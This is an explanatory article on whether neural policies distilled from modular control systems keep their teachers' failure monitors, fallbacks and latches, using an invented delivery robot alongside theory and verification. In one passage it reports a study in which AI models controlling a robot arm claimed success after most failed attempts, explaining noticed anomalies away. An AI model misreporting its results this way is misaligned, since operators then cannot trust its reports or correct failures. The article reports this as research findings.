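# Do neural policies distilled from modular systems keep their teachers' failure detection and recovery?

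## Teachers with monitors and fallbacks, and students that copy them

Many robots, vehicles and spacecraft run on modular software, in which one component estimates where the machine is, another plans its path, and another drives the motors. Engineers add other components solely to detect or handle problems. A *monitor* checks a signal or condition and reports when something is wrong. A *fallback* is a simpler or safer behaviour that the system switches to when a monitor fires, such as stopping or retrying a failed grasp.

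Engineers also use such systems as *teachers*. They record what the teacher does across many situations and train one neural network, the *student*, to do the same. Both are *policies*, meaning rules that map what a system observes, now or over time, to what it does next. An engineer can read the monitor's threshold in the teacher's code, but the student has only numerical weights and no line that corresponds to the monitor. The question is whether the student still detects failures and recovers from them as its teacher did.

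Distilled policies sometimes keep their teachers' failure detection and recovery, but copying alone does not ensure it. Recovery behaviour can carry over when the teacher shows it often and the student's inputs reveal when it is needed. In *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, Ha, Florence and Song (2023) built a teacher that checked each robot-arm task with a snippet of code and tried again after a failure. Their student learned to retry even though it never received the check. Safeguards that act rarely, or that depend on something the student cannot observe or remember, are much easier to lose. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five networks with the aircraft collision-avoidance tables they imitate. The networks matched the tables on 92–99% of the states that call for no action, but on only 57–70% of the states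 that call for an avoiding turn. Where the safeguard matters, engineers have to test for it directly, and it is safer to keep a monitor and a trusted fallback around the student while it operates, an arrangement called *runtime assurance*.

### A delivery robot with a latch

The example used throughout is an invented delivery robot that drives at 10 m/s and takes ten range readings a second. A monitor trips only after three bad readings in a row, and the robot then brakes to a stop. It stays stopped until an operator resets it, even if the sensor returns to normal before then.

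Control theorists describe machines of this sort as *hybrid automata*, models of systems that change continuously within a mode and jump between modes when certain conditions hold. Henzinger's *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* gives the standard example of a thermostat. The temperature falls in its "off" mode and rises in its "on" mode, and the heater may come on once the room is below 19 degrees. That condition is a *guard*, which permits the system to switch from one mode to another. In Henzinger's definition, each mode also has an *invariant*, a condition that must remain true for the system to stay in that mode. The "off" mode requires at least 18 degrees, so the heater must start by the time the room cools to 18.

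The delivery robot needs three modes and a counter, *c*, for consecutive bad readings.

| Mode | What happens in it | Guard for leaving | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Motors hold 10 m/s; each bad reading adds 1 to *c*, each good one returns it to 0 | *c* = 3 | Brake |
| Brake | Speed falls by 5 m/s every second | Speed = 0 | Hold |
| Hold | Robot stands still, whatever the readings | Operator's reset | Drive, with *c* = 0 |

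This robot must switch from Drive to Brake as soon as the guard permits it. The third bad reading comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and the robot travels 2 metres in that time. Braking takes another 2 seconds and 10 metres.

In the table, a good reading cannot move the system from Hold to Drive. This is the *latch*, a memory that keeps a system in its fallback after the triggering signal has returned to normal. Because of the latch, the system drives at 10 m/s in Drive but stands still in Hold when given the same good reading.

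Latches are common in real machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a small rover with a laser range sensor and a safety stop. After a stop, a human operator had to acknowledge it before the neural controller could drive again. Spacecraft carry layered versions called *FDIR* (fault detection, isolation and recovery). *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Bloem, Fey and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules for one such component on the satellite Eu:CROPIS, which has two identical control units and runs only one at a time. After a non-critical error, the software may restart the running unit or switch to the backup, but after a severe error it may only switch. It may switch once, and a stored flag then prevents another switch until ground control sends a reset. If the backup fails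 too, the satellite goes into a safe mode that it cannot leave without its operators.

### How and why engineers make the copy

The simplest way to train a student is *behaviour cloning*, which is supervised training on recorded pairs of observation and teacher action. With N recorded pairs (oᵢ, aᵢ) and a student π with weights θ, training looks for the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ),

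where ℓ measures how far the student's action lies from the teacher's. The formula contains no term for safety, and nothing in it marks one instant as more important than another. The teacher is also in control while the recording runs, so the data hold the situations that the teacher gets into. *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, changes this by running the student, having the teacher label the states it reaches, and retraining in repeated rounds.

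*Distillation* is the wider term for training a student on a teacher's outputs, which may be actions, scores or probabilities. Scores carry more information than the chosen action because they also rank the alternatives. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network on the scores that a table for the unmanned-aircraft system ACAS Xu assigns to five advisories: no action, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn.

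The network was meant to save memory. The table took over 2 GB, too much for certified avionics, while the network took 2.4 MB. The network also behaved more smoothly, because it is a continuous function and doesn't jump from one grid point to the next as the table does. In simulated encounters, it outperformed the table on most measures of safety and operation.

In other work, the motive for distillation is speed. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey, lists fast evaluation and constant run time as core reasons for imitating model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025) worked with a power tool whose processor must issue a command every millisecond, too little time for it to solve the problem. They trained a small network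 on solutions computed in advance. The network produces a command within microseconds, and in 97.99% of more than 35,000 test trajectories its error stayed below 2% throughout.

The last common reason is that the teacher works only in simulation because it relies on *privileged information*, which is data the student never receives, such as a simulator's true positions. Ha and colleagues' success checks queried the simulator for contacts and joint angles, which no camera provides on a real table. Their student receives two camera views, the gripper's own position data and a sentence describing the task.

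A network is not always the only way to achieve these goals. Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables into decision diagrams that return the same advisory as the original for every stored state. Each diagram takes 1.8–2.8 MB instead of 944 MB, and on a desktop computer it ran faster on average than the networks. However, the diagrams omit the scores, which the system needs when it meets several aircraft at once.

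### Four abilities that a student can lose separately

To keep the safeguard, a student policy has to notice the failure, switch to the fallback in time, carry out the recovery, and stay in or leave the fallback correctly. A copy of the delivery robot could do any three of these and fail at the other.

Failure detection can go wrong in two ways. The system can fail to respond to a failure (a *missed detection*), as when the robot drives on after the third bad reading, or respond when nothing has failed (a *false alarm*), as when it brakes after one. Designers trade one off against the other. Nesti and colleagues regard missed detections as more dangerous, yet they kept the rover's side thresholds tight because wider ones would have caused many needless stops in a two-metre corridor. A student usually has no alarm output to inspect, so testers have to infer detection from a change in its actions.

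That inference matters because a system can register an anomaly and carry on. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose AI models that control a simulated robot arm and leave a written record of their reasoning. On two tasks with visually subtle traps, the models reported success after 85% of failed attempts. In 69% of those false reports by the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the model had noted an anomaly in its record and explained it as normal. In one run, the arm's descent kept stalling against a transparent lid, which the model mistook for the floor of the box. These models are not distilled students, but the result shows that registering an anomaly does little good if the system doesn't then switch to a different behavior.

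Whether a system switches in time depends on its *delay*, the time from the start of the failure to the start of the fallback, and on how much time is left before harm. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) reports that, under the hardest pushes in simulated walking, a monitor gave 0.58 seconds of warning on average before the robot's torso hit the ground. Because this is an average, some falls could have come with almost no warning. The same delay is also more dangerous at higher speeds. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a learned monitor that needs 180–200 milliseconds per check, which is harmless for a robot at a packing table, but the delivery robot would travel about 2 metres in that time.

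The usual measure of recovery is the *recovery rate*, the share of runs with a failure or deviation that the system goes on to complete. The figure depends on whether the denominator is all failures or only attempted recoveries. In 40 runs on a real packing robot, *RoboMonitor*'s system detected 15 of 18 failures with no false alarms, and 13 of its 15 attempted recoveries worked, which is 87% of attempts but 72% of failures. To separate diagnosis from execution, Xie and colleagues told some models the hidden cause of their failure. Claude Opus 5.5 then recovered in 93% of runs, up from 43% when told only that it had failed. The weaker Sonnet 5.5 recovered in 61% even when told the cause.

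The ability to leave the fallback is the easiest to overlook. Some systems return to normal control automatically, and these need a separate condition for doing so. In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum with a neural controller and computed an index of instability. The safe controller took over when the index reached 1 and gave control back only once it had fallen below 0.1, a gap that stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly. In a latched system, which stays in the fallback until it is reset, the relevant errors are leaving before the reset and failing to resume after it. If a student of the delivery robot brakes perfectly but sets off again at the first good reading, it has failed to copy the latch.

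### Testing with faults, and why ordinary runs fall short

*Fault injection* means causing a failure on purpose to see how a system responds. A short set of trials is useful for the delivery robot. Two bad readings followed by a good one should change nothing, while three bad readings in a row should start the brakes at once. The robot should then stay stopped through a minute of good readings and start driving again after a reset. Each trial checks for a different behavior that the student may have lost. A test that ends when the robot stops doesn't check the latch, which should keep the robot stopped until the reset.

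Published tools take the same approach in more elaborate forms. The simulator in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) alters motor strength, joint limits and sensor feedback while a robot arm is moving. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) corrupts camera, laser and radar data in bursts of consecutive frames, at up to four levels of severity. Bursts suit a monitor that counts consecutive readings, since isolated errors would never trigger it. *BT-Agent* (2026) pairs each faulty condition with a normal one that has the same tasks and settings, and some of its faults return a success message for an action that never finished. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores detection, false rejection and the limits of fallback recovery, as well as whether the mission succeeds.

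Ordinary runs cannot replace such tests because they contain too few failures. Suppose the delivery robot trips its monitor once in ten hours and waits a minute for its reset. About 620 of the 360,000 recorded readings would fall in Brake or Hold, so a student that had learned only to drive at 10 m/s would agree with its teacher on 99.8% of the record. The collision-avoidance networks show the same pattern in a real system, though the size of the gap depends on training. Julian and colleagues preserved 72–74% of turning advisories in one network with an ordinary loss, and 90–94% when they penalised errors about the best advisory more heavily.

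Task success rates are similarly misleading about recovery. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested robot-arm policies from normal starting positions and from the middle of runs that had gone astray. The policy UnifoLM completed 98.83% of normal runs but recovered in only 48.00% of the others, while π0.5 completed 94.17% and recovered in 64.40%. Li and colleagues deliberately kept scenarios of medium difficulty, so the absolute recovery rates are a poor guide to daily use. That selection less easily explains why the policy with the higher normal success rate recovered less often.

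A success rate also doesn't show how often a system recovered from errors. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra made and repaired an error in 87% of its first-attempt successes. Two systems with equal success rates may therefore differ widely in how often they needed to recover.

### Three kinds of failure

Experiments on recovery use the word "failure" for different things, and a result about one need not hold for another.

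Some failures are the student's own errors, such as missing a grasp, knocking over a cup or drifting out of its lane while the sensors and motors work properly. Xie and colleagues divide such errors into slips, which repeating the same action can fix, and traps, where the plan is wrong and repeating the action fails again. A student that has learned to retry may handle slips well but traps badly. Some evidence suggests that policies are especially poor at repairing their own mistakes. On one of the two simulated platforms used by Li and colleagues, policies recovered from their own deviations in 15–20% of trials, while other policies recovered from the same states in 58–70%. Part of that gap is a selection effect, because every state came from a failure of the policy that had caused the deviation.

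Other failures begin with hazards in the environment, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car ahead braking. Nesti and colleagues threw a cardboard box in front of their rover, and the safety stop triggered within the sensor's 100-millisecond cycle. The rover had made no mistake, and because its sensor was working, the readings contained evidence of the danger.

When hardware or sensors fail, that evidence may be missing or false, as with the delivery robot's bad range readings. Some faults never appear in the student's inputs at all. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) records 30 incidents in a fleet of 96 robots. Nineteen began with a compute or network fault, such as a computer running out of memory, nine began with a fault in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors, and two involved robots that were not ready to run. If the computer that runs the student stops, the student can't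 brake, however it was trained, so the fallback has to run somewhere else.

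## When a student can and cannot learn a monitor

A student cannot respond to a fault that leaves no trace in its inputs. Even when there is a trace, the student may fail to learn the monitor because the recordings contain too few faults, or because its own small errors lead it into situations the teacher never met. It may also lack the memory the monitor relies on, or be unable to change its output as abruptly as the teacher does. Each obstacle has its own theory, and the delivery robot is simple enough to quantify all of them.

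### Rarity

As the ten-hour recording showed, a student that never falls back can still agree with its teacher on almost every step. If the teacher uses its fallback on one step in 1,000, the student can still match it on the other 99.9%, so losing the whole safeguard barely changes the average error that behaviour cloning minimises.

The decision that matters is the one to start braking, and it appears in only one of that recording's 360,000 readings. In the other 619 readings of the fallback, the robot is continuing a stop that has already begun, braking in 19 and standing still in 600.

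A short recording may contain no trips. If trips occur at random, on average once every ten hours, the probability that 20 hours of driving will contain none is e⁻², or about 14%. Collecting 100 trips would take about 1,000 hours.

### Compounding error

A student's mistakes change its later inputs. If the delivery robot's student doesn't start to brake at the third bad reading, it gets a fourth while the robot is still moving at 10 m/s. No recording contains that situation, because the teacher always starts to brake at the third.

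Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much damage this can do, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their bound. Let a run last T steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the student's average error rate on the states that the teacher visits. The argument then has three steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the student moves through the same states as the teacher would. The chance that the first mistake falls on step t is therefore at most εₜ, the student's error rate at that step on the teacher's states.
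2. After that mistake the student may be lost for the rest of the run, which adds a cost of at most T.
3. Adding up over all steps gives T × (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

The student's total cost therefore exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the excess grows with the square of T.

For the delivery robot, T = 1,000 is 100 seconds of driving. With ε = 0.001, the student makes one mistake per run on average while it stays in states the teacher visits. The bound allows an extra cost of 1,000, the maximum for a run of this length, so it guarantees nothing. A less pessimistic calculation assumes that each step carries an independent 0.1% chance of a mistake and that the student never recovers from one. The student then still spends about 368 of the 1,000 steps off course on average. Ross and colleagues also give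 an exact formula for a problem in which a system predicts a sequence from its own previous output, which yields about 284 mistakes with these numbers. If the teacher could quickly repair any single mistake, training on the student's own states lowers the bound, which is the idea behind DAgger.

Errors in behaviour cloning don't always compound in this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied students trained with *log loss*, which is log(1/p) when the student gives probability p to the teacher's action. They measure error over whole runs instead of single steps, using the probability ρ that the student and a deterministic teacher disagree anywhere in a run. The two produce the same run until they first disagree, so ρ is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Errors measured on the teacher's runs therefore carry over to the student's runs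 with no extra factor of T.

An average error of ε = 0.001 is compatible with very different values of ρ. If one run in 1,000 is wrong from start to finish and the rest contain no mistakes, ρ is 0.1%. If the mistakes are scattered independently, 63% of runs contain at least one.

In Foster and colleagues' bound, the student's expected payoff falls short of the teacher's by at most

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

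where R is the largest total payoff of a run, |Π| is the number of policies that the student could represent, n is the number of recorded runs and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length of the run does not appear. Suppose a safe run of the delivery robot pays 1 and any other run pays 0, with a million candidate policies and δ = 5%. The bound is then 140/n, so 14,000 recorded runs keep the student's failure rate within one percentage point of the teacher's, whether a run lasts 100 seconds or 1,000.

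The guarantee holds only if the teacher's policy is among those the student can represent, the total payoff does not grow with the length of the run, and the student uses the same weights at every step. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the student's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

The guarantee is also less useful when the monitor rarely trips. If the monitor trips in one run out of 1,000, a student that never brakes has a failure rate at most 0.1 percentage points above its teacher's, well within the guarantee's one percentage point. By the same formula, guaranteeing that the student mishandles no more than a tenth of the trips would take 1.4 million runs, of which about 1,400 would contain a trip.

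Whether the student can represent the teacher seems to matter in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained students to imitate teachers that controlled simulated walking robots. The teachers received the simulator's true state, while the students received only the last few observations. The students' shortfall grew strongly as runs lengthened from 50 to 450 steps. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks when the student could represent the teacher, so Song and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between student and teacher is a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data.

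### Compounding error with continuous commands

Both guarantees rely on the student matching the teacher's action exactly. This is a reasonable aim when the choice is between driving and braking, but less so when the command is continuous. A student that outputs 9.999 m/s when the teacher outputs 10 m/s fails to match it at every step, even if the difference is harmless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, asked how fast such small numerical errors grow. Their assumptions look favourable. The teacher is deterministic and smooth, and the effects of any disturbance die away exponentially, both under the teacher's control and with no control. The student has only the recordings and does not know the system's dynamics. It is smooth and memoryless, and if it acts randomly, the randomness is the same in every state.

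They proved that on some problems of this kind, every such student's error in operation over H steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the smallest error achievable on the recordings, up to a fixed ceiling. This holds whatever method trained the student. Ignoring the constants and the ceiling, an error of 0.001 that increases by 5% a step grows to 1 after 142 steps, which is 14 seconds of the delivery robot's driving.

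The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings because the teacher never deviates in one direction. Once the student matches the teacher on the recordings, each step multiplies a deviation in that direction by a fixed number. With one choice of the constants, the number is 1.5 + a in one system and −0.875 + a in the other, where a is the student's response. These numbers differ by more than 2, so for any a, at least one has an absolute value above 1 and deviations grow in that system. The best compromise is a = −0.3125, which makes deviations grow by 19% a step in both systems. A student that did nothing would be safe in either system, but it would not match the teacher on the recordings.

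Students with memory, abrupt responses or state-dependent randomness can avoid the error growth in this theorem's particular construction. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the system is unstable without the teacher, there are problems in which no student of any kind can avoid this growth, and the error can double at every step. The error grows at most in proportion to H if the teacher stabilises the system and the recorded states are *well-spread*, meaning that they cover a region smoothly instead of lying along a thin path. Random disturbances during recording can produce such data, but more recordings along the same thin path would not be enough.

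Some work narrows the gap between the two sets of results. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, analysed students that round continuous commands to a finite set of values and train with log loss. For these students, the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with run length, provided the dynamics are stable and the policy satisfies a smoothness condition.

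The delivery robot's choice among Drive, Brake and Hold is discrete, so Foster and colleagues' guarantee can cover the monitor. Steering angle and braking force are continuous, and the 2025 result gives reason for caution about them. A student could copy the monitor's decision correctly and still drift off course while stopping.

Students can reduce compounding error by acting on an observation from several steps earlier, when less error had built up, but this delays failure detection. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested such students in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* On 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, the best delayed students succeeded in 94.0% of attempts, against 68.9% for students that used only the current observation. But if the delivery robot acted on readings ten steps old, it would travel another 10 metres before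 it braked.

### Hidden information

Suppose the delivery robot's teacher also receives a signal from the building's doors, which the student never gets. In a certain corridor the signal calls for a stop 1% of the time, and the student's inputs are the same either way. A student trained on squared error chooses the speed v that minimises

0.99 × (v − 10)² + 0.01 × (v − 0)².

The minimum is at v = 9.9 m/s, a speed the teacher never uses. The student replaces the teacher's rare full stop with a permanent 1% slowdown, so it will still be moving at 9.9 m/s when the door opens.

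Students trained with other losses fail differently. A student trained on absolute error outputs the median, 10 m/s. A student trained with log loss learns that the probability of stopping is 1%. If it always takes the most likely action, it never stops. If it samples an action from the learned probabilities at each reading, it stops about once every ten seconds, regardless of what the door is doing. In general, the student learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over everything the student cannot see, which Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call *policy averaging* in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*.

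A better network cannot remove this loss. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), the highest agreement a deterministic student can reach with its teacher depends only on how ambiguous the student's observations are. In the corridor, that maximum is 99%, and a student can reach it by never stopping.

A teacher that has information hidden from the student can also end up never demonstrating caution. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game of four doors. One door needs a code and always gives 1 point. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2 points, so the student never sees the safe door opened. It learns to pick one of the other three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. Similarly, a robot's teacher that knows a blind corner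 is empty will take it at full speed, so the student gets no example of slowing down when in doubt. To avoid this, *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher from the start to information that the student can also obtain.

#### Diagnosability

A student can sometimes work out the hidden fact from a series of observations. Fault-detection engineers call the exact condition for this *diagnosability*, a concept that *A unified concurrent-composition method to state/event inference and concealment in discrete-event systems* (2021) traces to Sampath and co-authors in 1995. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) describes a system as diagnosable if observations reveal every fault within a bounded number of events.

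Consider two paths that the delivery robot might take. On the normal path its range sensor works and reports plausible distances. On the faulty path the sensor freezes and repeats the last plausible distance for ever. Now compare two students:

| What the student receives | Normal path | Faulty path | Diagnosable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a label, "good" or "bad" | good, good, good, good … | good, good, good, good … | No |
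| The distance in metres | 31.2, 30.2, 29.2, 28.2 … | 31.2, 31.2, 31.2, 31.2 … | Yes, if a moving robot never repeats a distance three times |

The student that receives labels cannot detect the fault, because the two paths look the same to it forever. More generally, a fault in a finite-state system is undiagnosable exactly when a faulty run and a normal run can produce the same observations forever. Sampath and co-authors' original method for checking this can take exponential time, but later methods take polynomial time.

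For a moving machine, the length of the delay also matters. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, describes a system whose faults always show eventually but may stay hidden for any number of steps. The delivery robot needs a limit on this delay. If an obstacle comes into view 20 metres ahead and braking takes 10 metres, the student has one second, or ten readings, to recognise the fault. Engineers also have to apply the test to the student's observations, because a teacher may diagnose a fault from motor currents that the student never receives.

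Diagnosability assumes that the possible runs are known, whereas real sensors are noisy. Song and colleagues studied systems that show their true state except with a small probability δ at each step. If the system moves predictably, a student that uses its whole history can infer the hidden states from earlier observations, and its total loss from copying a privileged teacher stays on the order of δ. If the motion is random enough, earlier observations reveal nothing about the present state, and the loss can grow with δH, where H is the number of steps. With δ = 0.001 and H = 1,000, δH is already on the order of 1, the worst possible loss. In their simulated humanoid with random motor noise, giving the student more past observations did not improve it.

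Some of the loss depends on the teacher. Song and colleagues trained teachers under more motor noise than the students would face, and some of these teachers produced better students. They attribute this to such teachers acting alike in similar states, so that confusing two states hurts the student's performance less. A monitor's response, by contrast, changes completely from one side of its guard to the other.

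### Memory

A student that receives only the current reading cannot distinguish the first bad reading in a row from the third, so it must respond to both in the same way. Suppose the sensor gives a bad reading 1% of the time by chance. A student that brakes at every bad reading will stop unnecessarily about once every ten seconds. The teacher, which waits for three in a row, will do so about once every 28 hours. A student that ignores bad readings has no false alarms but misses every real fault.

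The student cannot hold a latch either. In the ten-hour recording, about 359,400 good readings are paired with a command of 10 m/s and 600 with a command to stand still. Training with squared error teaches the student the average of these commands, 9.98 m/s, so it drives off at the first good reading after a stop. *Chronos* (2026) states formally that if two histories end in the same observation but require different actions, the correct action is not a function of the current observation.

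A short window of past readings is enough for counting, since three readings determine whether to brake. The latch is harder because, after a minute of standing still, the bad readings are 600 steps in the past, and a long enough wait would put them outside any fixed window. Longer windows also make learning harder, because the number of possible sequences of good and bad readings grows from 8 for three readings to more than 10¹⁸⁰ for 600.

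Experiments support this. *Workspace Models* (2026) reports that students trained on their full history succeeded less often as the task required a longer memory, and that their success appeared to level off even with more demonstrations. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) also found that lengthening the history often lowers performance. It adds a learned gate that uses the history only when needed, which raised the average success rate by 30.1% over long-history students on a set of memory tasks. *BPP* (2026) instead keeps a few key moments from the history. One example it gives is that a failure has occurred, which is the same fact a latch stores.

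More inputs can also create shortcuts. If the delivery robot's student also receives the robot's speed and its own previous command, it could learn to repeat that command until the robot has stopped or the operator resets it. This rule agrees with the teacher on 99.9997% of the readings in the ten hours, missing only the one where braking starts, but a student that follows it never brakes when it is in control.

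de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that access to more information can make a student worse in this way, by letting it rely on something that accompanies the teacher's action without causing it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists two well-known forms. In the *copycat problem* a student repeats its previous action, and in the *inertia problem* a driving student learns that a stopped car stays stopped. For the delivery robot, the inertia shortcut happens to be right during Hold, where standing still is what the latch requires. The copycat shortcut is disastrous in Drive.

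Whether data can expose a shortcut depends on how closely the shortcut matches the teacher's behaviour. The copying rule makes one error per trip, so recordings with many trips provide evidence against it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a student that learns to brake when the brake light is already on, because its camera shows the dashboard as well as the road. If the light came on in the same frame as the teacher's first braking command, it would predict the teacher's braking perfectly, and no number of recordings would favour the real rule.

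A student with memory can also be misled by its own past actions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied a game with five options, one of which was correct in each run, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. The teacher knew the correct option, but the student had to infer it from noisy feedback. Under some settings, students trained only on recordings picked an option at random and repeated it for 2,000 steps, so they were right in only one run out of five. They treated their own first choice as if the informed teacher had made it. In the same way, if the delivery robot's student fails to brake at the third bad reading, its history shows that it kept driving. In the recordings, the teacher kept driving when there was no fault to respond to, so this history can lead the student to keep driving too. Swamy and colleagues call this repetition "latching", which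 is unrelated to a monitor's latch.

### Smoothness

Monitors change a command suddenly, while neural networks usually change their outputs gradually. The relevant measure is the *Lipschitz constant* L, the steepest slope that the network can have anywhere. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂, the outputs satisfy

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ L × |x₁ − x₂|.

If the command has to change by J, the inputs must therefore differ by at least J/L. For example, a second rule for the delivery robot could command 10 m/s when the nearest obstacle is more than 12 metres away and 0 otherwise. A network with a slope of at most 2 m/s per metre needs at least 10/2 = 5 metres to go from 10 m/s to 0. It can start slowing 17 metres from an obstacle, where the teacher would still command 10 m/s, or reach zero only at 7 metres, or do something in between.

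The student's error near the limit has little effect on its average error. If recorded distances are spread evenly over 100 metres and the ramp is centred on the 12-metre limit, the student is wrong in only 5% of readings. Its error is 5 m/s at the limit but averages 0.125 m/s over the whole record.

The ramp matters more for some rules than for others. A robot driving straight at a wall would probably still stop, because the command keeps falling as the wall gets closer. The ramp does more harm when the input can stay just past the limit, as a sensor's confidence score might. The student would then keep moving indefinitely at a reduced speed, where the teacher would have stopped.

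A network's slope depends on its weights. With common activation functions, the slope of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' slopes, so four layers with a slope of 1.2 each can reach about 2.1. Training can produce much steeper networks, but engineers often limit the slope. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) does so to protect the student from noisy observations. A limit also restricts how suddenly the student's output can change. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that a single limit for all inputs can rule out the best policy, and *L2C2* (2022) argues for a loose limit where a small change of state should make the policy jump and a tight one elsewhere.

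The simplest way around the problem is to let the network choose between modes. It can produce one score for Drive and one for Brake, and the robot follows the higher score. Both scores may change gradually, but the choice switches abruptly where they cross. The crossing point can still be in the wrong place, so formal checks of aircraft networks concentrate on such boundaries.

### When a student can reproduce the monitor

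None of this makes a monitor impossible for a neural network to hold. A very small one can reproduce the delivery robot's monitor exactly, with two numbers as its memory: the counter c and a latch h that is 0 or 1. Let g be 1 for a good reading and 0 for a bad one, and let r be 1 when the operator resets the stationary robot and 0 otherwise. At each reading the network computes

c′ = min(3, max(0, c + 1 − 4g − 4r))

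h′ = min(1, max(0, h + max(0, c′ − 2) − 2r))

speed command = 10 × (1 − h′).

The first line is the robot's usual count of consecutive bad readings. The second sets the latch when the count reaches 3 and clears it only at a reset. Standard network units compute these sums, minima and maxima exactly. Readings are either 0 or 1, so the network never has to respond to values in between, and smoothness is not an obstacle.

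The example shows that a student can reproduce the monitor's behaviour only if its observations reveal the fault before harm occurs, its memory can hold whatever the guard and the latch depend on, and its output can change as sharply as the teacher's.

Training must also find the right weights. The recordings must contain enough examples of the monitor tripping, holding and resetting to penalize every shortcut the student could learn instead, and the student's small errors must not take it far from the recorded states. Ha and colleagues' robot arm, which learned to retry, had several of these conditions in its favour. Its teacher retried often, and a dropped object is usually visible to a camera.

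More data can cure some of the five obstacles:

| Obstacle | Do more recordings of the same kind cure it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Yes, but slowly, because few of them contain a fault | Injected faults; a heavier penalty for errors in the fallback |
| Compounding error | Yes for discrete choices, under Foster and colleagues' conditions; not in general for continuous commands | Recordings spread around the teacher's usual path; corrections of the student's own mistakes |
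| Hidden information | No | Giving the student the missing signal; limiting the teacher to what the student sees |
| Memory | No, if the student has none; if it has, more trips help to expose shortcuts | A stored counter and latch; a record of key events |
| Smoothness | No, while the slope limit stays in place | A choice between modes; a looser limit near the guard |

Where data can help, the kind of recording matters more than the amount. If engineers cover the delivery robot's sensor 30 times in an hour, they record the monitor tripping as many times as in 300 hours of ordinary driving. They also have to keep recording through each hold and reset, or the student will have no examples of the latch.

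## Formal verification of networks that replace explicit safety logic

Tests can check the delivery robot's latch only for particular waiting times, such as a minute or a week, but a proof can cover every possible wait. The small network that reproduces the robot's monitor stores a counter with four possible values and a latch with two, and it receives two binary inputs, so there are 32 combinations of state and input. In all eight combinations where the latch is set and no reset arrives, the latch stays set. The robot therefore never leaves Hold without a reset, however long it waits.

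*Formal verification* means proving such statements about a system, usually with a program. Most students are harder to check than this one because distances, speeds and angles take too many values to list, so the program has to work with whole sets of states at once.

### Sets of states instead of single runs

*Reachability analysis* computes all the states a system could reach from a given set of starting states. If none of the reachable states is unsafe, the system is safe from any of those starting states.

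For example, one rule commands the delivery robot to stop when an obstacle is 12 metres away or less. The robot drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, covering 1 metre between readings, and starts between 20.7 and 21.3 metres from the wall. Nine readings later it is between 11.7 and 12.3 metres away. This set of possible distances straddles the 12-metre guard, so the analysis splits it in two and covers infinitely many possible runs with two short calculations. From the nearer part, the robot brakes at once and, since braking takes 10 metres, stops 1.7 to 2 metres from the wall. From the farther part, it drives one more metre before braking and stops 1 to 1.3 metres away.

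*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) notes that no algorithm can decide exactly which states are reachable for nonlinear systems in general. Tools therefore compute sets that are somewhat too large, which is called *over-approximation*. A "safe" verdict is still valid because the computed set contains every reachable state, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. Suppose the robot starts braking 11 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and stops a metre short. If a tool could establish only that the robot's speed lies between 9.5 and 10.5 m/s, it would have to allow for a stopping distance of 10.5²/10, or just over 11 metres, and could not rule out a collision.

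When a student replaces the rule, its code no longer contains a 12-metre guard, so the analysis has to work out which commands the network can give for each set of inputs. A check of the *network alone* covers only inputs and outputs, such as whether the network always commands a stop within 9 metres of an obstacle. A student can pass that check and still hit the obstacle, because the robot needs 10 metres to stop. A *closed-loop* check also models the robot's motion and would find the collision.

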